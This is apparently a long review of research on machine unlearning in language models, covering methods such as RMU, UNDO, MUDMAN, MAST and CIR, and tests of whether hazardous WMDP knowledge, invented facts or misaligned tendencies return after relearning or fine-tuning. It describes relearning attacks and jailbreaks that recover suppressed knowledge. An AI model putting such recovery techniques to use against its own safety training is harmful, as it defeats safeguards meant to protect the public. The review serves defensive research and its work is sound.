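Deeb and Roger designed their test so that the training data cannot teach the answers. They take a set of independent facts, such as the years of various events in the twentieth century. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man appeared. The test then has three steps:

1. Unlearn all the facts.
2. Fine-tune the model on some of them, the set $T$.
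3. Measure accuracy on the rest, the set $V$.

If the unlearning only hid the facts, training on $T$ should weaken the hiding and bring back the facts in $V$ too. If it removed them, accuracy on $V$ should stay near chance.

The experiment used four kinds of facts: years of events, MMLU questions from different subject areas, WMDP questions, and randomly generated birthdays. Many WMDP questions overlap, so filtering left only 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, with 628 in $T$ and 157 in $V$. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the final test used four-option questions, so the test did not depend on the exact wording the model had unlearned.

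The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the methods were gradient difference, RMU (Li and colleagues' method) and training on random wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

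The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge remained, because the formula does not subtract guessing. For example, if the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%. Since guessing alone gives 25%, about 79% of the knowledge would have come back. Stronger unlearning made little difference. On the questions about years, most of the facts were still recoverable even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on other material to 25%.

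The result was different for the birthdays of invented people. No pretrained model knows these, so Deeb and Roger first taught them by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the same test. If the original model scored close to 100%, the unlearned models did about as well as one that had never been taught them. The recovery rate after RMU was still high.

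An earlier version of the paper reported that the birthdays came back as well. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

The correction also matters for TOFU and similar benchmarks, because they too teach invented facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, so these benchmarks may overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining. But Yoon and colleagues' experiments with TOFU showed that fine-tuned facts are not always easy to remove.

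Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect birthdays they knew to be in the weights. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. The first half was unchanged, so the facts still had to be there. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%.

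A low score after the test is weaker evidence than a high one, because training on some facts might not reveal the others if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. The test also requires that learning one fact does not help the model with another, which rules out most skills. Programming, for example, cannot be divided into independent halves, and the same is probably true of a tendency to threaten people.

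Later work still uses the test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a precaution by comparing methods at points where they have suppressed the facts equally well. Otherwise, a method that suppressed little has less to recover and can seem robust.

### Untargeted training

When a behaviour returns strongly after training that did not target it, the return is hard to explain as new learning. The clearest example comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch.

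In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and had it unlearn 500 photographs of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a classifier usually recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that photograph. A network retrained without the 500 photographs classified slightly under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods reduced accuracy to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the networks on only the retain set, which is the training data without those photographs. The retrained network's accuracy on the 500 photographs stayed the same, while the accuracy of some unlearned networks rose to nearly 100%.

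The comparison is slightly uneven, because the retrained network had already finished learning the retain set, while the unlearned networks had damage to repair. But repair cannot explain the result, because a healthy network that had never seen the 500 photographs recognised only about half of them. The unlearned networks' recognition of the other half must have come from traces of the original training.

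Recovery was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with images that the network had never trained on. A developer who tests only with new, unrelated data could therefore miss behaviour that training on the original data would bring back. Behaviour that doesn't return after untargeted training may still return under a more direct test.

### Looking inside the model

A probe is a small classifier used to read information from a model's activations. It can reveal knowledge that the model doesn't express, but only if the knowledge is active at the time. Deeb and Roger note that probes get low accuracy on models treated with RMU, although jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) can still extract the knowledge. For example, a probe can miss knowledge stored in a dormant neuron, because $v$ stays in the weights while the activation is zero.

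A successful probe can also mislead, especially when the behaviour is a tendency. A model needs some representation of threats to recognise one in a user's message, and a probe could detect that representation in a model that has never threatened anyone.

Researchers can also measure how far the activations have moved from those of the original model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent on Yi-6B, an open model, lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to zero. The average distance from the original activations rose to 31.7 on the paper's scale. After relearning, accuracy was 78.2% and the distance was only 1.0. The model seems to have returned to its old representations instead of building new ones. A control model that had never learned the material would show whether the relearning step produces the same representations without prior knowledge.

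TRIAGE, the method that Ataee and Triantafillou introduce, measures changes in how sensitive the model is to each weight. For every weight $i$, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a collection of texts $C$:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left( \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2$$

It then calculates how much these values changed during unlearning for hazardous texts, harmless texts from the same field, and general texts. When RMU made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn the WMDP material, the values changed by 7.1%, 6.0% and 0.2% respectively, so the update affected harmless biology and cybersecurity almost as much as the target. Two other methods, ATU and RSV, had done almost nothing, changing the values for hazardous texts by just 0.03%.

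A change this small makes removal unlikely, but a large change does not prove that the knowledge is gone, as Ataee and Triantafillou state. Deeb and Roger's results for RMU support this, since most of the knowledge was recoverable in a closely related Llama model.

### Distance in weight space

Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that the networks which recovered most easily had hardly moved from their original weights. They measured the ordinary Euclidean distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

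$$\|\theta_u - \theta_0\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

They also tested networks on the straight line between the original network $\theta_0$ and the unlearned network $\theta_u$, given by $(1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. When the second network had been retrained, accuracy collapsed partway along the line. Accuracy did not collapse for the methods that were easy to reverse, so a short path led back to the original network without passing through a region of low accuracy.

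Two methods were designed to make unlearned networks more resistant to relearning by moving their weights further from those of the original network. One adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the damage by training on the retain set. The other rewards distance from the original weights during training. Both produced networks that resisted relearning much better than those from earlier methods, but the most resistant networks also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

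Distance is easy to increase without removing anything in particular. A developer could add noise until the model stops working, and it would then be very far from the original. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, therefore measure which weights have changed. They rate a weight $W_{ij}$ as important for the forget set if it is large and its input is more active on the forget set than on the retain set:

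$$\mathcal{F}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \, \frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ are the sizes of input $j$ on the two sets, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Swapping the two sets gives the importance for the retain set, $\mathcal{R}_{ij}$. If $D$ contains the squared changes to the weights, their score is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D)$$

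It is high if the update changed mainly the weights that matter for the forget set.

As with the dormant neuron, the gradient of $W_{ij}$ contains the factor $x_j$, so training on the retain set cannot change the weight if that input is zero throughout the set. Dormancy can therefore keep a deletion from being undone, just as it can keep hidden knowledge from being unlearned. This protection weakens when an attacker has some of the forget set, because those examples activate the inputs again and let training change the weights.

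Chen and colleagues compared both measures with the amount of forgotten material that returned after training on forget and retain data together. Over 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for FRAG, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Six of these models came from their own pruning method, FRP, which deliberately targets the weights that FRAG counts. Without those six, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.74. The results for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU include a retrained model:

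| Model | Forgotten material, before later training | Forgotten material, after later training | General performance before later training | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 | not given |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 | 0.9 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 | 0.7 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.8 |
| Selective Pruning, an older method | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 | 120.6 |
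| FRP, strongest setting | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 | 111.5 |

Before the later training, the gradient-ascent model scored close to the retrained model on forgotten material. Afterwards it scored more than five times as high. FRP came closest to the retrained model but lost about a third of its general performance. Selective Pruning and FRP moved the model about equally far from the original, but more than twice as much of the forgotten material came back after Selective Pruning. FRAG separates pruning from ordinary training much better than it ranks ordinary training methods against each other.

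### Models with new weights

Training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned a behaviour is not enough to remove that behaviour. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with two small language models of 100 million parameters each, one trained on English and Korean and a control trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the control's next-token probabilities on texts in both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical.

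The bilingual model's outputs no longer showed any knowledge of Korean, but when Lee and colleagues trained it and the control on Korean text for up to 500 steps, it learned the language much faster than the control. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the control, and it learned Korean at about the control's speed. The models differed mainly in their starting weights, so the formerly bilingual model's weights must still have held some Korean. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills, showed the same pattern.

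This suggests a way to make unlearning last. The developer first suppresses the behaviour with an ordinary method, then trains a new model from random weights to copy the suppressed one. This second step is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The new model learns the old one's visible behaviour but picks up little of the ability that was only suppressed. In some of the experiments, the new model relearned the forgotten material almost as slowly as the control. The method worked less well when the first step left some of the unwanted ability visible, because the new model could copy that too.

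Training a new model from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), only partly destroys the old weights before the copying starts:

$$\theta_{\text{noised}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha \beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old model, so relearning is slower and the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computing and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

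UNDO's results were less impressive on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning of the WMDP material, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Even so, Roger thought scrubbing the weights with noise was more promising than meta-learning when the stakes are high and the developer does not know which attack to expect.

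The most direct control is a model whose pretraining data never contained the material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters text about biological threats out of the data before pretraining. The main difficulty is finding the dangerous text among billions of documents, and a filter will miss some of it or discard harmless text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to tolerate labelling mistakes. During pretraining, developers mask gradients so that the model stores material labelled dangerous in a chosen part of its weights, which they can then delete. When some labels were wrong, this method kept more of the wanted knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of forgetting. An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the forgotten knowledge as they did after RMU. But a developer has to choose this method before pretraining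 begins, so it cannot help with a model that already exists.

### When a return means that the behaviour was only disabled

How far a return supports Sondej's view that training only disabled a behaviour depends on how often the behaviour would appear in a model that had never learned it. Three of the experiments allow a direct comparison:

| What returned | Later training | Treated model | Control that never learned it |
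|---|---|---|---|
| Names of invented authors (Yoon and colleagues) | Questions about other authors' names | 70% | 0% |
| Labels of unusual photographs (Siddiqui and colleagues) | Other photographs | Nearly 100% in the worst cases | Just under 50% |
| Broad misalignment, treated with SFT (He and colleagues) | 2,000 examples of insecure code | 7.2% | 13.3% |

The results for the names and the photographs fit Sondej's view well, because the treated models far outscored the controls. In the third experiment, the control ended up more misaligned than the treated model, so the return of the misalignment is not evidence that the treatment had failed to remove it.

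General ability can also bring back a removed fact or behaviour without help from the later data. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that language models draw complex inferences, so not everything an examiner can extract is evidence that unlearning failed. A model that has lost the sentence "Lyon is south of Paris" may still be able to infer it from the coordinates of both cities. Similarly, a model can compose a threatening letter from general information about how angry people write and what their victims fear, even if no example of such a letter is left in its weights.

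Under Deeb and Roger's definition, a fact has not been removed if the knowledge left around it still depends on it, because the weights then contain information about the answer. This addresses the objection that a model could easily relearn a fact even after complete removal. For example, if a developer deleted Harry Potter but kept everything connected with him, a few new sentences might be enough to restore what was deleted. In practice, an attacker could use the remaining knowledge just as well as the deleted fact.

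A control is especially hard to find for tendencies such as flattery. Researchers cannot easily pretrain a model on human writing that contains no flattery, and they would first have to decide how much ordinary politeness to exclude too. A control is easier to find for a fault that researchers planted themselves, because they can use the model from before the planting, though that model may already have a weaker form of the fault, as GPT-OSS-20B did with misleading hints.

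## Restricting which weights an unlearning update may change

When Sondej and colleagues made a model unlearn the capital of France, its knowledge of other capitals, such as Rome, also weakened. The effect was usually a little stronger for countries near France. Only correct answers became less likely. The model was no less likely to complete "The capital of Italy is" with "Paris", so the update had not simply suppressed that word. The effect was also very weak in languages with other alphabets. Sondej and colleagues therefore suspect that the model had mostly lost the meaning of the English word "capital" in such sentences.

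If so, a few sentences about Rome and Madrid could repair that meaning and bring Paris back too. Sondej and colleagues argue that repairing such damage with a retain set takes a lot of compute and leaves some of the damage in place, because the original training had already used a great deal of compute to optimise the weights. They therefore limit which weights each update may change.

### How MUDMAN works

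Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, combine this restriction with two other techniques. The name stands for Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking And Normalization. The method uses a second copy of the model, called the adversary, which it trains on the material that the main model should lose. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on some retain text, add it to a running average, and use the average for an ordinary training step on the main model.
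2. Train the adversary on some forget text, so that it gets better at the unwanted material.
3. Using the adversary, compute the unlearning gradient, for example the gradient of the negative cross-entropy loss on that text.
4. Divide this gradient by its length, so that it always has length 1.
5. Set the gradient to zero for every weight where its sign differs from that of the running average, and use the rest to update the main model.

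After a certain number of rounds, the program replaces the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model.

The adversary provides the meta-learning, which keeps the unwanted circuit active so that unlearning can continue. Other methods typically train several adversaries, but Sondej and colleagues found that a single adversary trained for longer worked just as well.

Normalisation (step 4) stops the updates from fading late in unlearning. In one test on a very small model, the loss on forgotten Python code after relearning was 8.51 with normalisation and 4.80 without it. NPO instead weakens the update as the text becomes unlikely. MUDMAN keeps its updates at the same strength, so it depends on the mask to protect the rest of the model.

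### Masking compared with projection

Sondej and colleagues call step 5 Disruption Masking. If $u_i$ is the unlearning gradient for weight $i$ and $r_i$ is the averaged retain gradient, the masked gradient is

$$g_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(u_i) = \operatorname{sign}(r_i) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The update changes a weight only when the two signs agree, because then the same change makes the model worse on the forget text and slightly better on the retain text.

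A-GEM, a method from research on catastrophic forgetting, projects the gradient instead. It subtracts the part of the unlearning gradient that would affect the retain loss, using the same formula as the gradient projection that Azarbal and colleagues tested. Suppose a model has three weights, with an unlearning gradient of (0.4, −0.3, 0.2) and a retain gradient of (0.1, 0.2, 0.05). Leaving out normalisation, a small step of size $\eta$ has these effects:

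| Update | Gradient used | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0.4, −0.3, 0.2) | +0.29η | +0.01η |
| A-GEM projection | (0.42, −0.26, 0.21) | +0.29η | 0 |
| Disruption Masking | (0.4, 0, 0.2) | +0.20η | −0.05η |

The two gradients conflict only on the second weight. Projection still changes that weight almost as much as the plain update does, and offsets the harm with slightly larger changes to the other two. The harm is offset only on average across the retain text, so the model still gets worse on sentences that depend mainly on the second weight. Masking avoids this but reduces the immediate unlearning effect by almost a third. Sondej and colleagues found that projection helped, but less than masking.

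Masking also relies on a weight's average effect across the retain texts, though the weight can be useful for some and harmful for others. Sondej and colleagues tried a stricter rule that spared any weight that affected any retain text, in either direction, but it did worse. They also tried letting the update change only a fixed share of the weights, chosen to harm performance most on the forget set and least on the retain set. The best share was about half, which is roughly how often the signs agree anyway.

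Averaging the retain gradient over many batches helped, but averaging the unlearning gradient did not. Sondej and colleagues conclude that the method needs more accurate information about which weights matter for the retain set than about which matter for the forget set.

### The first layer of each MLP

MUDMAN also leaves most of the model's weight matrices unchanged during unlearning. Each layer of a language model contains a network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Its first matrix determines how strongly each neuron fires, and its second matrix turns the neurons' activity into output. Sondej and colleagues got the most robust unlearning by changing only the first matrices or, in newer models with gated MLPs, only the matrix that controls the gate. Changing the second matrices, or the query and key matrices that direct attention, harmed general performance too much.

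They think this works because only the first matrix can make a neuron dormant. If so, part of MUDMAN's resistance to relearning comes from neurons that stay dormant, which would disable an ability durably without removing it.

### Tests on three small models

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on Pythia-14M, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, which range from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to unlearn Python while keeping their performance on Wikipedia text. The forget set consisted of Python functions without comments, so that the models would not unlearn English too. In the other task, the models had to unlearn the molecular biology texts in the Pile, a large text collection, while keeping their performance on the rest. After unlearning, the researchers retrained each model on the forget set and measured how high the loss stayed.

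They rejected any run that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05, or about 5% less probability per token. They also tested only the largest model on the WMDP biology questions, because the two smaller ones did no better than guessing. For that test, they allowed accuracy on MMLU, excluding its biology and health questions, to fall by at most one percentage point.

Sondej and colleagues compared MUDMAN with TAR, a 2024 method by Rishub Tamirisa and others that also uses meta-learning. MUDMAN did better in every setting, and they reported a gain of 40%. However, they had adapted TAR to their own training loop and left out its first stage, which adds noise to the model's internal representations, so the gain over the full method could be smaller.

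They then removed MUDMAN's components one at a time. Masking made the largest difference and accounted for most of the lead over TAR. The adversary and normalisation clearly helped on WMDP, but in some other tests MUDMAN did as well without one or the other.

For each method, a search program tried hundreds of settings for those that gave the best result after relearning. This is fair to all the methods, but the settings were tuned to one kind of relearning, with a fixed learning rate and at most 300 forward and backward passes. Other kinds of later training might bring back more of what was removed. The relearning also used the forget set, so it cannot show whether MUDMAN removes an ability or only makes it harder to recover. Sondej and colleagues suggest Deeb and Roger's test for that.

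### Roger's objections

In the comments on the 2025 post, Roger asked for curves showing how performance recovered during relearning. Without them, he could not tell how much of the result came from stopping the relearning too early. Sondej replied that the next paper would include some.

Roger was also suspicious of a plot in which ordinary unlearning raised the retain loss sharply, because better settings might have avoided most of the damage. Sondej agreed that a lower learning rate would help, but said training would then take much longer. He suggested it might be better to present masking as a way to get the same unlearning, with the same damage, using less compute.

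The WMDP result seemed weak to both Roger and Sondej. Without any unlearning, the model's accuracy after the same retraining was 43.5%. Since MUDMAN had raised the loss on the biology texts by about 0.3, Roger would have expected a larger drop in accuracy. Sondej blamed poor selectivity and the small overlap between the biology texts and the WMDP questions. He had since seen a larger drop with a more targeted forget set and a newer technique that removes shared representations before computing the gradient.

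Roger thought the weak result fitted a broader trend, in which meta-learning gives little protection against attacks not used in training. Sondej said that meta-learning had seemed fairly general in his experiments, though he had not checked this rigorously, and that he was now getting good results without it. Roger's doubt also applies to erosion, because an adversary trained on the forget set simulates only one kind of later training, and a developer cannot know in advance what others will train the model on.

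### Choosing tokens

A developer can also restrict which tokens in the forget set contribute to the update. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, point out that gradient ascent on a document penalises even words such as "that" and "she". Their method uses two assistant models, for example one trained on all the data and one trained only on the retain set. It selects a token if the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the assistants give it differ by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

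$$|p_1 - p_2| > \gamma$$

In the sentence "She was born in Kuwait City", both assistants might assign "in" a probability of about 0.9, but the assistant that has seen the forget set might assign "Kuwait" 0.8 and the other 0.01. The method would then apply gradient ascent to "Kuwait" and up to two tokens on either side, while also training normally on the retain set.

Wan and colleagues tested token selection on TOFU and on MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC news articles. On MUSE-News, the original model scored 0.64 on questions about the articles to forget and 0.55 on questions about those to keep. Gradient difference lowered these scores to 0.00 and 0.17. With token selection, using counts of word sequences as the assistants, they were 0.01 and 0.20. The model still lost almost two thirds of its score on the articles to keep, though Wan and colleagues call the improvement on these articles remarkable.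 On TOFU, token selection raised the score for retained authors from 0.39 to 0.44 but lowered the score for general facts from 0.73 to 0.62.

Token selection might also make unlearning last longer. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent mainly suppressed a stock opening, and token selection should shift some of the update from that opening to the author's name. Wan and colleagues did not retrain their models after unlearning, so they have no evidence on this.

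Sondej and colleagues tried a related restriction on the output. Gradient ascent can make an unwanted token less likely by raising the logits of other tokens, which may hide the unwanted token without erasing anything. They replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with one that lowers the unwanted token's logit relative to the average logit. This sometimes worked better, but not reliably across datasets.

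### Choosing attention matrices

Other methods first try to find the parts of the model that matter for the forget set, then update only those parts. *SIMU* (2025) lists methods that select whole layers, individual weights or neurons, and notes that most of the experiments used older models that fill in missing words, such as BERT.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, choose among attention matrices. They trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the answers. They then tried to make the models worse at three kinds of problems from the MATH dataset: geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. Their method, MAST (Mechanism-Aligned Selective Targeting), gives each of the 112 attention matrices a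 score:

$$s = \rho \, \log\left(1 + \|\Delta\|^2\right) \left(1 + |c|\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change that reinforcement learning made to the matrix, $\rho$ is the share of that change outside the main directions of the original matrix, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $\Delta$ and the forget gradient. MAST performs gradient ascent on the 96 matrices with the highest scores and freezes everything else, including the MLPs. The table gives the number of problems each model solved:

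| Model and update | GSM8K (of 256) | MATH, to forget (of 150) | MATH, to keep (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before unlearning | 188 | 45 | 77 |
| All weights | 172 | 22 | 56 |
| MAST, same learning rate | 190 | 37 | 76 |
| MAST, twice the learning rate | 182 | 28 | 71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before unlearning | 171 | 41 | 74 |
| All weights | 143 | 33 | 46 |
| MAST, higher learning rate | 176 | 32 | 57 |

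At the same learning rate, MAST did much less damage to Qwen2.5 but also made it forget much less. Qwen3 allows a fairer comparison because both updates removed about the same number of target problems. On Qwen3, MAST preserved far more of the other abilities, although the model still lost 17 of the 74 MATH problems it should have kept.

MAST's ranking may contribute little. Any random set of 96 matrices shares at least 80 with the set MAST chooses, and Qwen2.5 still solved 182 to 186 GSM8K problems after updates to random sets, compared with 190 after MAST. Zhou and colleagues argue that the choice of matrices matters more than their number, because updating the 64 lowest-ranked ones removed only one target problem. But updating the 32 highest-ranked ones also removed only one. Much of the benefit may come from freezing the MLPs.

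It is also unclear whether MAST removed what reinforcement learning had taught. Qwen2.5 solved 34 of the target problems before this training and 43 after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added only two more. MAST removed eight, more than reinforcement learning had added. It also made the worked solutions less likely but the correct final answers more likely, which suggests it disrupted the model's reasoning without erasing the answers. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the ability returned after further training.

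### Whether the update must reach particular weights

MUDMAN changes the MLPs and avoids the query matrices, while MAST changes every query matrix and freezes the MLPs. The two methods target different abilities, but the contrast raises the possibility that a model can unlearn through many different sets of weights.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct forget some of TOFU's invented authors. They focused on the rows of each MLP's second matrix, where earlier research suggests that models store facts. With each of three published methods, they picked the 10% of rows that seemed most relevant to the forgotten authors and applied NPO only to those rows. For comparison, they also applied it to a random 10%.

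They scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, with higher scores being better. Choosing rows at random did slightly better than any of the three methods. The random rows scored 0.529 on Llama and 0.582 on OLMo, while the methods scored 0.491 to 0.525 on Llama and 0.508 to 0.542 on OLMo.

Since the methods might have picked the wrong rows, Lee, Hwang and colleagues then built models in which they knew the right ones. They fine-tuned each model on the authors to keep, then taught it the authors to forget while changing only a random 10% of the rows. They then unlearned the second group by changing either the same rows or a different 10%. With NPO on Llama, the score was 0.619 for the same rows and 0.625 for the different ones. The difference was not significant for any of the four unlearning methods on either model, with every p-value above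 0.3.

These results show that an update can score well without changing the rows that store what the model learned about the forgotten authors. When the update could change only the other rows, those rows stayed exactly as they were, so the information must still have been in the model, as it was in Deeb and Roger's experiment with the two halves of a model. Changing the rows that store the information might still make unlearning last longer, but the main comparisons did not include relearning.

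Other studies found that the choice of which weights to change affects how well unlearning withstands attempts to recover the knowledge. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) examines parameter vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, but directly deleting them removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attack.

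Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, also report a large difference between ways of choosing which components to change. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), they distinguish the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the answer. If unlearning changes only the extraction, the fact still appears in the model's activations, and an attacker may find another way to read it. They therefore expected changes to the lookup stage to be more robust.

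### Facts stored in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning is harder to reverse when it changes the weights that store the information. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights outside the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. Training on a group's details could change only the weights assigned to that group. Unlearning was meant to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

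They compared three existing methods with an "oracle", which performs gradient difference only on the weights that stored information about the people to be forgotten. Their precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from this set shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight outside it, so chance performance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the oracle scored 0.915, while SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no reference model, scored 0.515. The other two methods, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, try to locate the knowledge first but did no better.

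The researchers then fine-tuned the models on details of other people and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details came out at least once in 200 attempts. The fine-tuning changed only the last two layers, where the original training had stored none of the details. Any details that came out, except those matched by chance, must therefore have survived the unlearning. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a great deal, SimNPO less and the oracle least.

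But the oracle had also suppressed the addresses more thoroughly before the attack. On the smaller model, 1.6% of the tokens in the forgotten addresses still matched after the oracle's unlearning, compared with 17.7% after SimNPO. For phone numbers and driving licences, both methods had lowered this figure to 6.3% or less, and both resisted the attack equally well. Boglioni and colleagues do not explain why MemFlex, despite its poor precision, leaked no phone numbers on the larger model.

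The comparison also lacks the control that Lee, Hwang and colleagues used, an update restricted to the same number of randomly chosen weights, so the oracle's advantage could come from changing fewer weights rather than the right ones.

### Later training on unrelated data

None of the experiments with MUDMAN, token selection, MAST or known storage locations tested whether the forgotten material returns after training on truly unrelated data. Sondej and colleagues retrained on the forget set. Boglioni and colleagues came closest, but they trained on other people's details in the same question format. Similar data brought back forgotten names in Yoon and colleagues' experiments.

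There is still a reason to expect masking to reduce erosion. In the three-weight example, the plain unlearning step raises the second weight, while training on the retain text lowers it, so later training on similar text would lower it again and undo part of the unlearning. With masking, the unlearning step leaves the second weight unchanged and moves the other two in the same direction as training on the retain text does.

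This argument applies only to later data that resemble the retain set used for the mask. If a developer computes the mask from Wikipedia articles and someone else later trains the model on chat logs, the gradients may have different signs, and the new training could reverse changes that the mask allowed.

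## Removing shared representations before computing the update

Disruption Masking decides separately for each weight whether an unlearning update may change it. But Sondej and Yang (2025) found in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that the damage from an update tends to run along whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. They made a model unlearn the capital of France, and used the effect on its knowledge of Italy's capital to decide what to leave unchanged. When they spared individual weights, the update still harmed the model's knowledge of Spain's capital 33% as much as it weakened a paraphrase of the target fact. Sparing whole rows and columns reduced this to 5%.

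Their method, CIR, therefore filters the signals that produce the update instead of the update itself. CIR is the newer technique Sondej had mentioned to Roger.

### The two factors of an update

A weight matrix $W$ turns a vector of incoming activations $x$ into an output $y = Wx$. Backpropagation then computes $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. For a single token, the gradient for the matrix is the product of these two vectors:

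$$\nabla_W L = \delta \, x^\top$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\delta_i x_j$. If $x_j$ is large for almost all text, almost every text changes column $j$, and the same is true of $\delta_i$ and row $i$.

The similarity between the updates for two tokens is also a product:

$$\cos(\delta x^\top, \, \delta' x'^\top) = \cos(\delta, \delta') \, \cos(x, x')$$

If the activations have a similarity of 0.95 and the output gradients 0.88, the updates have a similarity of about 0.84. Sondej and Yang measured this similarity in Llama-3.2-1B between the updates for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The Paris update had a similarity of 0.54 with the update for the German version of the same sentence, but only 0.04 with the Portuguese one. The Paris update was therefore much closer to the update for a different fact in English than to the update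 for the same fact in Portuguese.

Removing the shared part of either factor reduces the overlap between updates. CIR removes it from both.

### The algorithm

CIR changes only the MLP matrices. It works as follows:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activations entering each matrix and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the main directions of each collection of vectors by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on.
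3. Run the forget set through again and remove these directions from every new activation and gradient vector.
4. Multiply the remaining vectors to form the update, scale it to a fixed length and apply it.
5. Train on some retain text if desired, and recompute the main directions after each pass, because they drift as the model changes.

Step 3 treats the average activation as an extra main direction and removes it first. If $m$ is the average scaled to length 1 and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the directions from PCA, then

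$$x' = x - (x \cdot m)\, m, \qquad x_{\text{pure}} = x' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (x' \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

The same formula applies to the output gradients. Sondej and Yang used 24 directions for activations and 36 for gradients, but any number from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. Removing only the average worked poorly. They also tried setting individual elements of the vectors to zero, but each element helps represent many different things, so this removed useful information too.

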